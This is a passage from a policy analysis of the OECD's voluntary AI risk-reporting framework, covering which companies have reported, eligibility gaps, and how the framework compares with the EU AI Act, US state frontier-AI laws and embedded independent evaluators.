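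This gap matters because companies that can choose which risks to discuss tend to cover some much more than others. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, including any reports they found under the Hiroshima framework. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. This group was small and did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew their sample. In a separate exploratory analysis, 71 of the 100 largest companies described at least one measure against AI risks, but companies rarely linked a measure to a specific risk.

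Companies may manage more risks than these figures suggest, because public documents show only what a company chose to publish. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Some of the companies in the sample also fund the research group that produced the study, though the authors say that none of them influenced the work. Readers can check the objection to version 2.0 against the questionnaire without relying on the study's data.

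Saeri and colleagues want all large companies to report on a small common set of risks, and to add others according to their industry and their role in AI. A bank, for example, would report on AI-enabled cyber threats because of its size and on fraud because of its industry. If it deployed AI, it would also report on the risks of several agents interacting. For the measures, Saeri and colleagues point to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard under which an organisation lists every control and justifies including or omitting it.

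Companies may fear that naming their risks would help attackers. Saeri and colleagues reply that a company can acknowledge a security risk without describing its defences in detail. The extra work is probably a bigger obstacle, since the OECD designed version 2.0 partly to make reporting easier for small companies. Matching the questions to an organisation's size and role would limit that work. The OECD could try this without redesigning the framework, because it already asks organisations for their role and, optionally, their size.

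## Missing developers and the comparison with binding law

Because reporting is optional, even a framework with better questions could miss the developers whose systems might do the most harm. Where the law already requires those developers to disclose how they manage risk, a voluntary report might add nothing.

### Who has reported

On 30 November 2026 the OECD's list contained 60 reports by 44 organisations, with 25 reports from the first round and 35 under version 2.0. Sixteen organisations had reported in both years, and 19 reported for the first time in 2026. These counts include Google in both years. Its first report dates from April 2025, and one American report from 2026, listed without a company name, is very probably also Google's.

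Version 2.0 broadened participation most in France, which held the G7 presidency when the OECD launched the new version in Paris. No French organisation reported in the first round, but ten did in 2026, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Japan had eight reports, the United States seven and Canada four. Few of the newcomers appear to train large models themselves. The clearest exception is Cohere, a Canadian maker of language models.

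Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the strongest public models, reported in both rounds, as did Microsoft. The framework therefore includes at least some leading developers, but participation does not guarantee detailed disclosure. Anthropic's first report consisted mostly of links.

The nine first-round participants that had not reported again were ABEJA, ai21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. Some of these lapses matter less than others, since TELUS Digital's parent company, TELUS, filed a new report and Amazon's report was only a month past its first anniversary. SoftBank's report was more than 19 months old.

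Pledges have been a poor guide to which organisations would report. When the OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, it published the names of organisations that had promised to use it, 56 if Google is included. By the end of November, 21 of them had filed. First-round participants were much more likely to file, with 11 of the 16 that pledged doing so, compared with 10 of the 40 newcomers. Amazon, SoftBank, Mistral AI, Capgemini and Zalando were among those that had not filed. Another 14 organisations, including Anthropic and NTT, filed without having pledged.

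The OECD set no deadline for the pledges, so no organisation has broken its pledge yet. It encouraged organisations to report by 1 September to be part of its next review, and is still accepting reports for that review. But only four reports appeared in November, none of them from an organisation that had pledged.

### Absent by choice or by rule

Meta, Mistral AI and xAI are eligible to report because they are based in OECD countries, but none of them has. Meta and Mistral sat on the OECD task force that informed the original questionnaire. Mistral has pledged to report, but Meta has not. Nor has xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX.

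It is unclear why Meta and xAI have stayed out. The work involved is unlikely to be the main obstacle for companies of their size. They may see little to gain, because there is no penalty for staying out and no guaranteed reward for reporting. Bogen and colleagues noticed the same weakness in the first round, when fewer than half of the 17 task-force organisations reported. OpenText has since reported, but eight of the 17 still have not. A few of those eight, such as the French testing laboratory LNE, have less reason to report because they mainly examine other people's systems.

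Developers based in China cannot report even if they want to, because China meets none of the eligibility rule's three conditions. The rule is loose enough for Infosys to report from India, which is not an OECD member. The OECD does not define "based in" a jurisdiction, so a Chinese company might try to report through a subsidiary in an eligible country, but none has done so.

This is a serious gap in a framework meant for advanced AI, because Chinese companies make some of the most capable models that anyone can download. A business in Tokyo or Paris can build a product on one of these models and report on it as a deployer. The report may describe the business's safeguards in detail but contain almost nothing about how the developer tested the model.

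Bogen and colleagues list 13 Friends Group countries that the same rule excludes: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Indonesia and Thailand have begun joining the OECD, and membership would make their organisations eligible. Bogen and colleagues want the OECD to admit organisations from every Friends Group country now. This would be an easy change, and it makes little sense to ask governments to promote a framework that their own companies cannot use. The change would not bring in China, which does not belong to the group.

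### What binding law requires

A developer that ignores the framework may still be subject to binding regulation. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU Code of Practice, which is separate from the G7's Code of Conduct. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still meet the duties and show compliance in some other way.

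artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out what signatories promise. They keep detailed documentation on each model, including its training data and energy use, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies that build on the model can also ask for documentation and should normally receive it within 14 days.

Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks, meaning risks on a very large scale, have further commitments:

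- they write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it;
- they go ahead with development and release only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they have set out in advance;
- they send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards before release;
- they report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected;
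- they give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions for monitoring after release, and do not retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith.

The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Risto Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The OECD's only sanction, by contrast, is to remove a company from the brand page.

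Three US states have passed laws aimed at large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois goes further on verification with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

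| Regime | Binding? | Public? | Who checks? | Who is covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | No | Yes, the whole report | Nobody checks the substance | Developers and deployers in eligible jurisdictions |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is; signing the Code is optional | Mostly not | The AI Office, with some access for outside evaluators | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risk |
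| California SB 53 | Yes | Safety frameworks are; incident reports are not | State authorities; no required audit | Large frontier developers |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | Safety frameworks are | State authorities; no required audit | Large frontier developers |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Yes | In part | Independent auditors from 2028 | Large frontier developers |

California's law may also affect what companies can safely write in a voluntary report. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about how they manage those risks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Read literally, the ban would cover a report to the OECD. If so, a developer that falsely claimed to have a testing programme for such risks could face a penalty from California, even though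 the OECD had published its report without checking it.

Binding law also has gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, but still works partly with definitions that the providers chose. A provider decides what "safe" means, which test result settles a question and when to stop testing, and it does not have to disclose these as decisions. The Office could therefore receive every document it asks for and still not see why a company stopped testing when it did.

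### Whether EU law makes the framework redundant

Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter argue in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026) that the framework complements the EU rules. They rely on a June 2026 mapping by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation that Ségerie has led. CeSIA found that 80% of version 2.0's questions address matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the EU requirements. A company that has prepared evidence for the AI Act can therefore reuse much of it in a report, which also lets the company present its practices to a worldwide audience and compare them with those of its peers.

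The 58% applies only to the questions in the first group, so about 46% of all the questions have strong or partial alignment with the EU rules. For roughly another third, the EU rules cover the same subject but the match is weaker, and a fifth of the questions have no EU counterpart. Because the 46% includes partial matches as well as strong ones, the share of answers that a company could take directly from its EU paperwork may be much smaller.

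Even if the two sets of questions matched closely, readers could still learn different things from the answers. Suppose a model helps someone disrupt a power grid. Under the EU Code of Practice, the provider must report the incident to regulators within days. Under the OECD framework, the provider describes how it generally handles incidents, in a report it may update once a year, and need not mention this one. The AI Office also receives the company's full safety framework, including its risk tiers, while a reader of the OECD's website may learn only that the company has set thresholds.

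The framework is close to redundant for the AI Office where it overlaps with EU rules, because the Office can obtain the same information in a fuller form. The public has less access to that information. Saeri and colleagues note in *Unmitigated?* that disclosure under the AI Act consists of notices to people as they use a system and technical documents for regulators. The EU Code of Practice encourages but does not require providers to publish their model documentation, and it asks for public summaries of safety frameworks and model reports only in some cases. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* (2025) reports that a group of members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed elements on public transparency to be removed from the code at the last minute.

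Ségerie and Salter are therefore right that a public report can add something to the EU rules. But the framework doesn't make public the documents that companies send to the AI Office. Each company writes a separate account for the OECD, so two companies could send the AI Office equally thorough documents and publish very different reports.

The framework probably adds the most public information about organisations with the fewest legal disclosure requirements. The largest developers already publish a good deal about their models, and California now requires them to publish safety frameworks, so a report that mostly links to those documents adds little beyond a common index. RATP and Malt do not have to publish a frontier safety framework, and a report may be the fullest public account of how they manage AI. Such reports are useful to these companies' customers but do little about catastrophic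 risks from the most powerful models.

Public reports could also help with the problem Martino Lena describes. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices about safety visible without dictating them. Version 2.0 already includes a question about such choices, covering who decides whether to deploy a system and on what evidence. If a company answered it fully, the AI Office could compare the public answer with the company's internal records, and outsiders could object to the reasoning. The OECD could add questions about what result would stop a release and when testing counts as finished.

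### Outside checks without a law

A voluntary scheme can include verification. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

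These arrangements have already shown why outside checks matter. In November, METR concluded that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated how much its AI progress was accelerating. A reader with only Anthropic's report could not have found that out.

Still, embedded assessors are a weaker safeguard than an audit required by law. The company picks them and agrees on what they may examine, and a developer can decline to have any. In 2028, Illinois will remove that choice for the developers it covers. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed something similar for Europe, with EU safety teams working inside frontier labs.

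The OECD could use such checks without doing them itself. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies disclose independent audits, and this could easily extend to embedded assessors. Each company would link to what the assessors published and note any redactions it had made. Anthropic and OpenAI could include this in their next reports even if the questionnaire doesn't change.
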